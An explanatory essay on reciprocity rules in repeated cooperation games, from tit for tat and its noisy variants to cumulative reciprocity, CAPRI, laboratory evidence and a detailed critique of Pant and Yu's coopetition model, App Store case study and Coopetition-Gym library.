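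The force increased in every pair, by an average of 3.2 newtons over eight turns, or about 38% per turn. These players therefore had a response strength of about 1.38, although they were aiming for 1.

A second experiment tested twelve people alone to find the cause. A motor pressed on the participant's left index finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the force on the same finger. Participants consistently pressed too hard when they used their right index finger directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensation a movement will cause and reduces it, so a self-applied force feels only about half as strong as the same force from outside. The joystick breaks the usual link between movement and sensation, so the prediction fails.

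This error multiplies the response strength. Suppose a person's own force feels weaker than it is by a factor of K, and they intend to return r times the force received. They press until the force feels right, and so return Kr times the force received. The exchange therefore escalates when Kr exceeds 1, even if r is below 1.

Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, found further evidence that the error is proportional to the force. Some earlier studies had suggested that people press too hard by a roughly fixed amount, which would make forces climb by equal steps rather than by a constant percentage. Valè and colleagues compared direct pressing with using a slider or joystick in three datasets, and a proportional error fitted better in all of them. In one dataset, with about 120 participants, K averaged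 1.61. In another, it was 1.45 among young adults and 1.97 among older ones. At K = 1.61, two people would each have to aim for less than 62% of the force they felt to avoid escalating. The growth per turn may differ from K, because people's memory of the force they are trying to match is also biased.

These experiments are about touch, so they don't show that people also underestimate the favours they withhold. If people did, the consequences would be similar. Suppose both firms follow the capped rule with r = 0.8 and m = 3, which should let any dispute die out. If each firm's real cuts are 1.5 times as large as it believes, the effective strength is 1.2 and the real cap is 4.5 days. After a shared dispute, they settle at almost three days below their usual level. Each firm believes it is withholding only two days and sees the other withholding three.

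## Recovery after a single lapse

Even firms that judge each other's help correctly sometimes fail to help. Suppose the firms again lend a whole team or nothing, with b = 3 and c = 1, and both have lent for years. This month A means to lend, but its team falls ill, and B sees only a refusal.

### One mistake under four rules

The table shows what happens after a mistake, marked with an asterisk, when both firms use the same rule. The percentages are the chances that a firm refuses. Generous tit for tat is the borderline version, in which a firm overlooks two refusals in three.

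| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat: A | D* | C | D | C | D |
| Tit for tat: B | C | D | C | D | C |
| Generous tit for tat: A | D* | C | D (11%) | C | D (1%) |
| Generous tit for tat: B | C | D (33%) | C | D (4%) | C |
| Contrite tit for tat: A | D* | C | C | C | C |
| Contrite tit for tat: B | C | D | C | C | C |
| Win-stay lose-shift: A | D* | D | C | C | C |
| Win-stay lose-shift: B | C | D | C | C | C |

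Under tit for tat, B punishes A's refusal, A punishes B's punishment, and so on. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) describes such a pair as locked into a cycle, and only another mistake can end it. Generous tit for tat has the same cycle, but each retaliation has only a one-in-three chance, so the cycle soon ends.

Contrite tit for tat adds a notion of fault. A firm that refuses without cause is at fault until it next lends. While at fault, it lends and doesn't retaliate against the other firm's retaliation. B's refusal in month 2 is justified, so A doesn't retaliate and the quarrel ends. Each firm has then given one favour without return, and each is 2 worse off than if nothing had gone wrong.

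Win-stay lose-shift, the all-or-none rule with k = 1, needs its usual month of mutual refusal to recover. A gained by refusing and refuses again, while B lost by lending and switches to refusing. Both do badly that month, so both go back to lending. This is unfair, because A made the mistake and loses 1, while B loses 5.

### Why tit for tat falls to one half

In each month of the tit-for-tat cycle, one firm means to lend and the other means to refuse. If the firm that means to refuse lends by mistake, both lend from the next month on. If the firm that means to lend refuses by mistake, both refuse from the next month on, until another mistake restarts the cycle.

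Let ε be the small chance that a move goes wrong. A pair leaves mutual lending at a rate of 2ε a month, because either firm can slip. It returns from the cycle at a rate of only ε, because only one of the two possible slips leads back. For these flows to balance in the long run, the pair must spend twice as much time in the cycle as in mutual lending. The same reasoning applies to mutual refusal. The pair therefore spends a quarter of its time lending together, half in the cycle and a quarter refusing together, and each firm lends in

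1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

of all months. It averages 1 a month, as it would if both firms tossed coins.

Making mistakes rarer only delays this outcome. If both firms start by lending, the chance that either lends in month t is

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ/2.

At ε = 1%, that is 83% in month 20 and 57% in month 100, so tit for tat is much less fragile in short relationships than the long-run figure suggests.

The other three rules lose cooperation only in proportion to the error rate. One mistake leads to 1.5 refusals on average under generous tit for tat, two under contrite tit for tat and three under win-stay lose-shift, counting the mistake itself. At a 1% error rate, pairs using these rules lend about 98.5%, 98% and 97% of the time, respectively.

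### Leniency and forgiveness

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) distinguishes leniency, which is not punishing the first defection, from forgiveness, which is returning to cooperation after punishing. People often call a rule forgiving when they mean either one.

| | Returns to cooperation | Never returns |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes at once | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
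| Waits first | Tit for two tats | Lenient grim trigger |

(Lenient grim trigger defects forever, but only after two or three bad rounds in a row.) Gill and Rosokha (2026) use much the same two dimensions in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* to sort the ten strategies they offered to 394 students.

After a single lapse, leniency is more useful than forgiveness. Two firms playing tit for two tats, or two playing lenient grim, ignore A's mistake and lose only the missing favour. Two tit-for-tat firms keep retaliating against each other, even though tit for tat forgives readily.

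### The case for generosity

In 1985 Per Molander asked how generous a player should be when moves sometimes go wrong. If both players overlook a defection with probability q, each mistake leads to an average of 1/q one-sided rounds, so the pair does better the more it overlooks. Molander's answer is to overlook defections as often as a partner strategy can, which is one defection in three with the scores of Axelrod's tournaments.

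Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund also arrived at generous tit for tat in 1992, by letting a varied population of reactive rules evolve. Defectors spread first, then a small group of players close to tit for tat displaced them, and finally generous tit for tat took over. In *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) saw a similar sequence when simulated players could remember only one round.

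A generous firm loses heavily against a partner that never lends. At the borderline, it helps such a partner in two months out of three and loses 0.67 a month. Tit for tat loses one favour and then stops lending. Win-stay lose-shift, which lends to such a partner every second month, is also vulnerable, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes.

Whether generosity is worthwhile depends on how the other firms behave. Suppose that mistakes are rare, relationships are long, and every other firm either plays tit for tat or always refuses. A generous firm ends its quarrels with tit-for-tat partners and averages about 2 with them, while a tit-for-tat firm would average 1. The generous firm does better overall if fewer than 60% of the others are constant refusers. If it overlooked only one refusal in ten, that threshold would rise to 91%. Its quarrels would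 last much longer, but that matters little if mistakes are many years apart. Molander's maximum therefore makes most sense where mistakes are common and constant refusers are few.

Generous tit for tat does not distinguish mistakes from attacks, so it forgives both equally often. To tell them apart, a player needs a longer record of the other player's moves.

### Keeping a running balance

Cumulative reciprocity, the rule that Li and colleagues propose, uses the simplest such record. B counts how many times each firm has refused since the beginning, and lends as long as

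A's refusals − B's refusals ≤ Δ,

where Δ is B's tolerance. With Δ = 1 and a balanced record, A's mistake raises the difference to 1 and B carries on lending. If A slips again before B has slipped, the difference reaches 2 and B refuses once. A sees that it is in debt and doesn't retaliate, and the difference returns to 1.

Against a partner that always refuses, B lends twice and then stops for good. However long the relationship lasts, a partner can't get more than Δ + 1 refusals ahead, whereas a generous tit-for-tat firm keeps giving indefinitely. The rule separates mistakes from attacks because two well-meaning firms' occasional mistaken refusals partly cancel over time, while an attacker's refusals accumulate on one side.

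Li and colleagues derive an exact cooperation rate for two such players. When errors are rare, each mistake leads on average to (2Δ + 2)/(2Δ + 1) refusals, including the mistake itself. This is because the difference is equally likely to take any of 2Δ + 1 values, so one mistake in 2Δ + 1 pushes it over the limit and brings one retaliation. At Δ = 1, this is 1.33 refusals per mistake, fewer than under any of the four rules above. Even with a 10% error rate, the pair cooperates 87% of the time, and the maximum possible is 90%.

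They also prove that a player using the rule gets the same average payoff as their opponent, whatever the opponent does. Two players using the rule are in equilibrium when there are no errors, but with errors, a player gains slightly by always cooperating instead. The rule also works poorly with some cooperative partners. When it is paired with win-stay lose-shift, all four combinations of moves occur equally often, so each player cooperates only half the time.

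In the evolutionary simulations, a single version of the rule competed with 14,641 one-round rules at a 1% error rate. That version took over when the payoff from mutual cooperation was only modestly higher than the alternatives, and win-stay lose-shift took over when the payoff from cooperation was high. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) studies a related rule, which keeps a running tally of how consistent the two players' moves have been.

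### Repairing errors without being exploited

Cumulative reciprocity needs a count that goes back to the first round. Yohsuke Murase, Seung Ki Baek and others have looked for rules that work similarly but use only a short, fixed number of recent rounds. They want a rule that is both a partner strategy and a rival, meaning that its user never earns less than the opponent in the long run. A partner has to forgive mistakes and a rival has to punish attacks, but the user cannot tell which has happened.

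When players can make errors, no deterministic rule that remembers only one round can both sustain mutual cooperation and ensure that the co-player never earns more. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports only eight rules that do both with two rounds of memory. With three rounds, it reports about seven trillion, or roughly four in every ten million possible rules. Two of the rules that do both show how this is possible.

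| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT-ATFT: A | D* | D | C | C |
| TFT-ATFT: B | C | D | D | C |
| CAPRI: A | D* | C | C | C |
| CAPRI: B | C | D | C | C |

TFT-ATFT uses a memory of two rounds. It plays tit for tat until its user defects by mistake, then switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of the partner's last move, until both players are cooperating again. In month 2 A refuses because B lent in month 1. In month 3 A lends because B refused in month 2, and B then copies A by lending. B plays tit for tat throughout and never has to guess at A's motives. Each player checks only for its own mistakes, and an attacker who doesn't make amends gets no more from B than it would from tit for tat.

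This works as long as both firms agree on what happened. If B misreads a move that A carried out correctly, A doesn't know there is anything to repair. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019) notes that the rule can still correct misreadings if they are much rarer than mistaken moves.

CAPRI remembers three rounds and takes its name from the initials of its five instructions: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for your own mistake, punish the partner's defection once, recover when either player cooperates during mutual defection, and in every other case defect. After one slip, it makes the same moves as contrite tit for tat. No rule that is also a rival can recover faster, because the player who didn't slip has to defect at least once in response.

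Remembering a third round lets a firm see who started a quarrel. Suppose B refuses to lend in month 1 without provocation. In month 2, A refuses as punishment while B lends, and in month 3, A lends while B refuses again. If A remembers only months 2 and 3, it sees its own refusal followed by B's, just as it would if A had refused by mistake and B had fairly punished it. A would therefore accept B's refusal as punishment and lend. B could repeat this every four months, earning 7 each time to A's 3. If A also remembers month 1, it can see that its own refusal was the punishment, and it stops lending.

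CAPRI's first four instructions are so precise that none of them applies to either firm if A slips again in month 2, when it should be accepting its punishment. Both firms then refuse until another mistake leads them back to cooperation. This would matter a great deal at an error rate of one in ten, but it hardly matters at one in a thousand. In simulations at about that lower rate, CAPRI did very well against one-round rules.

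The short-window rules can use a measure similar to the running count. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) extends CAPRI to larger groups and notes that the resulting strategy's instructions depend mostly on the last moves and on the difference in past defections. A cumulative reciprocator tracks the same difference, but over the whole relationship instead of a few rounds.

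### People in noisy games

Fudenberg and colleagues tested what people do when they can't be sure what a partner intended. They had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated donation games. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, for an average of eight rounds. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. The benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At b/c = 4, they also ran sessions with an error rate of 1/16 and sessions with no errors.

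People cooperated in 32% of moves at b/c = 1.5 and in 49%, 61% and 59% at the higher ratios. The next table compares the error rates at b/c = 4. The last three rows are estimates of how many players used each strategy, based on everyone's last four games.

| | No errors | 1/16 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperated just after partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
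| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Tit for tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Tit for two or three tats | 0% | 66% | 29% |
| Always defect | 7% | 5% | 23% |

Errors made people more lenient and more forgiving. They were more lenient at the lower error rate, even though a defection was then more likely to be deliberate. Fudenberg and colleagues call this surprising.

About two thirds of the estimated strategies in the noisy games used more than one round of history, compared with about a quarter in games without errors. A longer record helps a player judge whether a defection was intended. Suppose 23% of partners always intend to defect and the rest intend to cooperate, with the computer reversing one move in eight. If a partner defects in the first round, the chance that it meant to cooperate is only 32%. If it has cooperated twice and then defects, the chance is 96%. A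 player who remembers only one round has to treat the two cases alike. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, criticize rules such as tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift for lacking any such inference about the other player's mind.

Lenient play also scored well. At b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8, tit for two tats earned an expected 29.7 points a game against the strategies people actually used, compared with 21.0 for constant defection. Win-stay lose-shift would have earned 25.4, but there was no sign that anyone used it in the sessions with that error rate. It recovers quickly only when the partner follows the same rule, and many people may find it unnatural to cooperate straight after mutual defection.

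A partner who defects every second round can still exploit tit for two tats, but hardly anyone tried this. Errors make some lenient rules safer. Under lenient grim trigger, a first defection goes unpunished if moves never go wrong. If moves can go wrong, a single error can then trigger permanent defection. At b/c = 4, the two-round version is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%, but not without errors.

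Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed the same data after adding a candidate rule they call Payback, which prescribes the same moves as contrite tit for tat. Payback's estimated share was between 7% and 17% in the six treatments, and the share of tit for tat fell to zero in four of them. So some people who seemed to be copying their partner may have been making amends. Bigoni and colleagues also calculate that Payback is an equilibrium in every treatment, even at b/c = 1.5, where Fudenberg and colleagues had stated that permanent defection was the only equilibrium.

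Payback also fits the pattern of cooperation better than tit for tat does. Cooperation rose most when b/c increased from 1.5 to 2, and Payback is a good reply to a partner who is equally likely to use Payback or always defect when b/c is at least 2. The equivalent threshold for tit for tat is 2.5.

Li and colleagues ran their own online experiment, in which 172 people each played at least 20 rounds with one partner. Cooperation was 73% without errors and 63% when the computer reversed one move in ten. The eight rules they tested predicted people's choices equally well without errors. With errors, only cumulative reciprocity, with a tolerance of 3, correctly predicted all 20 choices for a substantial number of people.

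This support is weaker than it looks because the screen showed how often each player had cooperated so far in every round, which gave players the rule's running count. The other seven rules also did not include tit for two tats or tit for three tats, which were common in the Harvard games. Fudenberg and colleagues had tested rules that cooperate until the partner's share of defections passes a limit, and found no sign that players used them. However, those rules are not quite the same as this one, because they ignore the player's own defections.

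### How many rounds people use

Most newer estimates come from games in which every move is carried out as intended, and in those games one round of memory explains much of how people play. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. In their best simple description, some people nearly always defect, and two groups of cooperators differ mainly in how readily they cooperate in the first round. After that, a cooperator cooperates about 90% of the time if both players cooperated in the previous round, 30% if only one did, and 10% if neither did. They also tested for two rounds of memory, and the results supported the focus on one.

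This description fitted better than any mixture of fixed rules such as tit for tat and grim trigger. *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* groups players by how similarly they behave and finds five clusters closer to the familiar rules, including those two, though with moderate deviations. Romero and Rosokha (2023) asked people for their strategies and let them randomise. Most did, but their strategies became less random with experience and moved towards tit for tat, grim trigger and constant defection.

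After one of two cooperators defects, players who follow Backhaus and Breitmoser's percentages both cooperate in the next round only 9% of the time and both defect 49% of the time. That harshness is understandable in a game without errors, where every defection is deliberate. The Harvard players, who knew that one move in eight or sixteen was an accident, gave their partners more chances and looked further back before giving up on them. Their games were too short to show whether anyone would look back much further than three rounds.

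## A model that combines a window, a capped response and trust

So far the window, the response strength and the cap have mostly appeared one or two at a time. In April 2026, Pant and Yu combined all three in one model and added trust. They study coopetition, the mix of cooperation and competition in relationships like that between Apple and the developers who sell apps through its store. They also suggest AI agents could use the model as a rule for dealing with one another.

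### The equations

Firm A's reaction to firm B depends on four quantities.

1. The signal, s, is B's cooperation level this month minus B's average over the previous k months.
2. The response is tanh(κs), which is always between −1 and 1. A larger κ makes A react more sharply to small deviations.
3. A's sensitivity is ρ₀D^η, where D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much A depends on B.
4. A's trust in B, T, also runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the response.

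Together they give a reciprocity term, which the model adds to A's payoff:

λ × T × (1 + ωD) × ρ₀D^η × tanh(κs).

The weights λ and ω are constants. A's payoff also includes its own material payoff and a share of B's. This share grows with A's dependence and trust.

In the reference setting, k is 5 and all other constants are 1. If D = 0.5 and T = 0.8, the term can range from −0.6 to 0.6. If D = 0.9, it can range from about −1.4 to 1.4. Dependence therefore raises the cap as well as the response strength.

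Trust changes after every round. For signals between −1 and 1, the rules are:

- After a good signal, T rises by 0.10 × s × (ceiling − T).
- After a bad signal, T falls by 0.30 × |s| × T × (1 + 0.5D).

The ceiling is 1 − R, where R is the damage to B's reputation. A bad signal raises R by 0.60 × |s| × (1 − R), and in every other round R shrinks by 3%.

Pant and Yu describe trust as eroding three times as fast as it builds. That is the ratio of the two rates, but the actual changes in trust can differ by much more. At T = 0.8, with D = 0.5 and an undamaged reputation, the strongest bad signal lowers trust by 0.30, while the strongest good signal raises it by 0.02.

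Reputation also gives the model a second memory that lasts much longer than the window. One full-strength defection raises R from 0 to 0.6, so trust can be at most 0.4 immediately afterwards. R then takes about 23 rounds to halve, whatever the value of k.

Because trust multiplies punishments as well as rewards, A punishes a partner less when it trusts that partner less. At D = 0.5, each full-strength defection cuts trust by at least 37.5%, so A's response to a third defection in a row is less than 40% as strong as its response to the first. Gradual, by contrast, punishes each new offence more severely than the last.

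### What the tests could show

Pant and Yu tested the model at 15,625 parameter settings, covering every combination of five values for each of six parameters. They set six targets in advance.

| Target | Share required | Share reached | Guaranteed by the formulas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation emerges in a prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 97.5% | No |
| The response to a bad signal is negative | 95% | 100% | Yes |
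| Cooperation recovers within 2k rounds of one defection | 80% | 87.9% | No |
| The response is over 1.5 times as strong at D = 0.8 as at D = 0.2 | 90% | 100% | Yes |
| Cooperation is higher when trust and reciprocity are both high | 90% | 100% | Largely |
| The response is never larger than 1 | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The model was certain to meet three of the targets. The tanh function always has the same sign as its input and never exceeds 1. In the fourth row, the sensitivities alone give a ratio of 4^η, which is at least 2 for every value of η that Pant and Yu list. The model was also almost certain to meet the fifth target, because it multiplies trust by sensitivity. The size of the trust effect is still informative. In one experiment, the players settled at a cooperation level of 5 when initial trust was 0.3, 15 when it was 0.6 and 25 when it was 0.9.

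It is also unclear which settings Pant and Yu tested, because the main text and the appendix list different ones.

| Parameter | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| ρ₀ | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 to 1 |
| η | 0.8 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| κ | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 3 |
| k | 1 to 20 | 1 to 16 |
| Initial trust | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.95 |
| Sixth parameter | λ, 0.5 to 2 | D, 0.2 to 1 |

Some of Pant and Yu's results fit the parameter values listed in the appendix, and others fit those in the main text. They report an average ratio of 4.5 between high-dependence and low-dependence responses, which is the average of 4^η over the appendix's values of η. The main text's values would give 8.2. They also report that cooperation emerged in only 44% of cases when ρ₀ and trust were at their lowest values, 0.5 and 0.3, which match the main text's list.

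The 97.5% figure also conflicts with two other reported rates. Pant and Yu state that cooperation emerged in 92% of cases at lower values of η and in 85% at higher ones, so the average across both groups cannot exceed 92%.

### When a return to normal counts as generosity

In the linear rule for the two firms, A compared B's average over the window with a fixed level of ten days. Pant and Yu's signal instead compares B's latest move with B's average, so a past lapse makes the latest move look better by lowering that average.

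Suppose B normally sends ten days of help and k = 4. The table shows the signal when B sends six days in month 1 only and when it sends six from month 1 onwards.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lapse, moving baseline | −4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| One lapse, fixed baseline | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting cut, moving baseline | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
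| Lasting cut, fixed baseline | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A one-month drop of size d gives a signal of −d that month and +d/k in each of the next k months, so B gets credit for generosity when it has only gone back to normal. After a lasting cut, the signal fades to zero within k months, and A then treats the lower level as normal.

Over a long relationship, the positive and negative signals cancel out, regardless of what B does. Each day of help raises the signal when B gives it, then lowers it by the same total over the next k months as part of the standard. If A responded in proportion to the signal, a partner that always sent two days of help would get the same long-run response as one that always sent ten.

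The cap reduces the effect of one large lapse relative to several small acts of help, because it shrinks large signals more than small ones. With κ = 1 and help counted in days, the single lapse in the table leads to a response of −1.00, followed by four responses of +0.76, for a total of about +2. If trust falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after the lapse, the total is still positive, at about +0.4.

Pant and Yu's own software example has the same problem. A platform provider keeps its programming interface stable at a level of 18 for four quarters. The level drops to 8 when the provider makes a disruptive change, then returns to 17. A developer who depends heavily on the platform looks back four quarters.

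| Quarter | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's level | 8 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Average of the previous four | 18 | 15.5 | 15.25 | 15 |
| Signal, moving baseline | −10 | +1.5 | +1.75 | +2 |
| Signal, fixed baseline of 18 | −10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Pant and Yu give the averages for quarters 6 and 7 as 16.25 and 16. The signal is also positive on those figures, but they report that the developer's response stays negative at first. The quality of the developer's app falls from 14 to 6 and recovers only to 10 by quarter 8. Low trust can't explain the negative response, because it can shrink a positive response but not make it negative. A fixed baseline of 18 would give the negative response they describe.

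They recognise part of the difficulty, warning that moving averages can drift and hide a general decline. They recommend fixed baselines where a contract or service standard defines what each side owes. Otherwise they prefer moving averages, because a fixed standard can become outdated. For example, if B permanently lost half its staff, A would punish B for ever under a fixed baseline of ten days.

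### How long recovery takes

Pant and Yu claim that cooperation returns to its earlier level between k and 2k rounds after a single defection. Their proof derives a positive signal, +d/k, for the rounds after the defection, but then puts −d/k into the response function, as if A were still seeing a shortfall. With the correct sign, A has reason to punish only the defection itself, and the bounds of k and 2k rounds no longer follow.

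Recovery can take far fewer than k rounds. Suppose each firm's help next month is its usual level plus r times the signal, with k = 10 and r = 0.2. After a four-day lapse in month 1, A sends 0.8 days less than usual in month 2, and B sends 0.16 days less in month 3. From month 4 on, both are within a tenth of a day of their usual levels.

Recovery can also fail altogether. With k = 1, the signal is the change since last month, so every return to normal triggers an equal and opposite reaction. At r = 0.5, if both firms have room to send more than usual as well as less, they end up alternating forever between about 1.3 days above and 1.3 days below their usual levels. The same response strength would have ended the quarrel quickly under the linear rule with a fixed baseline.

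Pant and Yu report two sets of single-defection runs, and their recovery times differ.

| Window (k) | Claimed range, in rounds | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5–10 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 10–20 | 19 | Incomplete after 15 |

In both sets, recovery is slower when the window is longer. Pant and Yu present this as a trade-off between deterrence and forgiveness. The k = 1 runs exceed the claimed maximum.

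The slow recovery suggests that the simulations did not use the stated signal. In the second set with k = 5, for example, the response stayed negative for five rounds after the lapse. This would happen if A compared B's average over the window with a fixed standard, which would give a signal of −d/k for k rounds, as in the second half of the proof. Recovery would then take at least about k rounds but could still exceed 2k, since it could take 16 months or more in the linear model with k = 5.

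### Whether reciprocity gives an agent a reason to cooperate

Pant and Yu also derive a minimum level of reciprocity for cooperation. They conclude that a cooperative equilibrium exists when

ρ₀ > c′ / (λT(1 + ωD)κ),

where c′ is the cost of one more unit of cooperation. The formula seems reasonable, since it makes cooperation easier when trust is high and harder when helping is expensive. But the derivation assumes that A can raise its own reciprocity term by cooperating more, and it can't. The signal in that term is B's present action minus B's past average, so nothing A does this month changes it. A receives the same bonus or penalty whether it helps or not.

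The published algorithm has the same gap. It repeatedly finds each agent's best action while holding the others' actions fixed. The reciprocity term is then a constant, so the result should be the same at any ρ₀. Yet Pant and Yu report that two players in a prisoner's dilemma moved from a cooperation level of 0 to 10 when ρ₀ rose from 0 to 1. Their simulations presumably linked responses to actions in some other way. (The share of B's payoff that A receives can give A a reason to help, because B's payoff depends on A's action. That incentive would exist without any reciprocity.)

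A's help today could still benefit A by changing what B does later, and Pant and Yu mention this possibility in their proof. To turn it into an argument, they would first have to explain why B acts on its own reciprocity term, since B can't change that term either. They could multiply the term by the agent's own contribution, so that a partner's kindness makes helping more rewarding. They would then need to compare what A gives up now with the discounted value of B's later help, and check that no other pattern of behaviour, such as a lasting cut, would benefit A more.

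The moving baseline makes that comparison unfavourable to cooperation. Suppose B sends its usual help plus r times the signal, and A withholds one day. B sends r days less than usual next month, then r/k days more than usual in each of the following k months. If the firms don't discount the future, A gets back everything it lost and keeps what it saved by withholding the day.

With b = 3, c = 1, r = 0.8, k = 4 and δ = 0.9, A saves 1 by withholding help for a day and loses only 0.49, so it comes out ahead. If B judged the same day against a fixed baseline, A would lose 2.16. At these values of b, c, r and k, no continuation probability makes cooperation worthwhile under the moving baseline. B's response deters a very patient firm least, because such a firm values the later repayment almost as much as the help it lost. In the standard repeated game, by contrast, patience supports cooperation.

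### The App Store case study

Pant and Yu also applied the model to Apple's App Store from 2008 to 2024. They simulated 66 quarters with three players: Apple, large developers and small developers. Cooperation levels ran from 0 to 1. They estimated large developers' dependence on Apple at 0.88 and Apple's dependence on large developers at 0.66, based on the services each side needed.

In this simulation, responses change actions directly. Each quarter, a player's cooperation level moves by 0.12 times the sum of its reciprocity terms, drifts 5% of the way back towards its baseline, and varies slightly at random. The baseline moves towards recent actions at a rate of 8% a quarter, so the influence of older actions fades gradually, unlike in an average over k quarters. Pant and Yu list a four-quarter window among the parameters, but it doesn't appear in the equation, so the case study doesn't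 test it.

They also entered the main events by hand. In quarter 36, developers' cooperation drops by 0.15 to represent anger over Apple's commission. In quarter 48, when the game maker Epic sues Apple, large developers' cooperation drops by 0.40 and Apple's by 0.25. In quarter 54, Apple's cooperation rises by 0.20 as it cuts its commission for small developers.

Pant and Yu scored the simulation against the historical record on 12 indicators in each of five phases, leaving out those that didn't apply. It earned 43 of 51 points, or 84.3%, just above their threshold of 83%. It got all five points for the timing of the phases, but the dates of the main events were inputs. Without those points, the score would be 38 of 46, or 82.6%.

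The simulation scored zero for response size in both the tense years before the lawsuit and the crisis, because it underpredicted how far cooperation fell. Pant and Yu suggest that the tanh function may limit responses too much, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason. At their value of κ = 1.2, the function makes the response to a drop of 0.40 only about 7% smaller than a linear response would be.

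The low adjustment rate matters much more. With trust at 0.6, its level just before the crisis, Apple's drop of 0.25 would lower large developers' cooperation by only about 0.02 in the next quarter. Most of the simulated collapse therefore comes from the drop of 0.40 that Pant and Yu imposed, not from reciprocity.

The scoring is also inconsistent. The appendix gives half a point for the size of the response in the tense years and a full point in the crisis, but the main text gives zero for both. The appendix's individual scores add up to 48, but its summary gives 43.

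Pant and Yu also simulated what would have happened if Apple had cut its commission in 2019. Average cooperation was 12% to 18% higher and trust did not collapse. But they built much of this result into the scenario by reducing the crisis shock to large developers from 0.40 to 0.10.

### The public simulation environment

Pant and Yu also publish Coopetition-Gym, a free Python library of 20 environments for training and testing learning agents. Five of the environments concern reciprocity. In the simplest, *ReciprocalDilemma-v0*, two identical agents each choose a cooperation level from 0 to 100 in each of 100 rounds. By default, k is 5, ω is 0.6, and κ, ρ₀, η and λ are 1. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Classes* sets D at 0.5 for both agents. A related environment pairs an employer with a worker who depends more on the employer than the employer does on the worker, so the worker's sensitivity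 is more than twice the employer's.

On this scale, κ = 1 again makes the response almost all-or-nothing. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, say it nears its maximum at about 1.5 units from the baseline. The default settings also produce a positive response to a return to normal, as if it were generous. After a one-round drop of 10 units, the response is −1.00 for one round and then +0.96 for five rounds.

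A defection lowers the partner's reward under the environment's formula, because each agent's reciprocity term depends on what the other agent did. The documentation incorrectly states that a defection lowers the defector's reward.

The term's effect depends on which description of the environment is correct. *Coopetition-Gym v1* adds the term to an agent's payoff, while the environment's own page uses it to multiply the payoff. At full trust, the term lies between −0.65 and 0.65. Adding it to a payoff of around 148, typical under the library's standard payoffs, would change the reward by less than half a percent. If the multiplier were 1 plus the term, the reward could change by up to 65%.

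The standard payoffs also leave little to gain from cooperation. An agent that contributes a units keeps 100 − a, earns 20 ln(1 + a) from its own contribution, and shares a joint bonus of 0.65 times the geometric mean of the two contributions. If ReciprocalDilemma uses these payoffs with equal shares, two purely selfish agents would each contribute about 23 and earn 148.0. They would do best together by contributing about 29 each, which would earn each of them 148.5. If they each contributed 60, as in the documentation's sample code, they would each earn only 141.7. An agent trained on these payoffs would therefore gain little from learning reciprocity, and a high contribution would not show that it had learned to cooperate well.

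## Reciprocity in groups of three or more

Until now, each firm has had one partner, so withholding help affected only the firm that had provoked it. In a larger group, firms often help one another through a common pool, and a firm that withholds its help hurts every other member. Suppose n firms share such a pool. A day of help still costs the giver 1 and is worth 3, but the pool divides that value equally among the other n − 1 firms. With n = 2, this is the original donation game.

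### How group size dilutes a response

Suppose each firm looks back one month and responds to the group's average:

next shortfall = r × average of the other members' last shortfalls.

If A withholds one day, the average that each other member sees falls by only 1/(n − 1) of a day. The others cut their help by r days in total, but A's share of that help was only 1/(n − 1), so A loses rb/(n − 1) in the next month. The others then see one another's cuts and respond to those as well. If A goes back to full help and doesn't discount the future, its total loss is

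rb / (n − 1 − r(n − 2)).

This loss is at least c, the amount A saved, when

r ≥ (n − 1)c / (b + (n − 2)c).

If A discounts the future, δr replaces r. The table uses b = 3 and c = 1, with r = 0.8 in the first three rows.

| Group size (n) | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average, in days | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A's loss in the next month | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| A's total loss | 2.40 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
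| Smallest r that deters, no discounting | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Smallest r that deters, δ = 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.74 | none below 1 |

A saves 1 by withholding the day, so r = 0.8 deters A in a group of five but not in a group of twenty. In the larger group, three quarters of A's loss comes from the other firms punishing one another.

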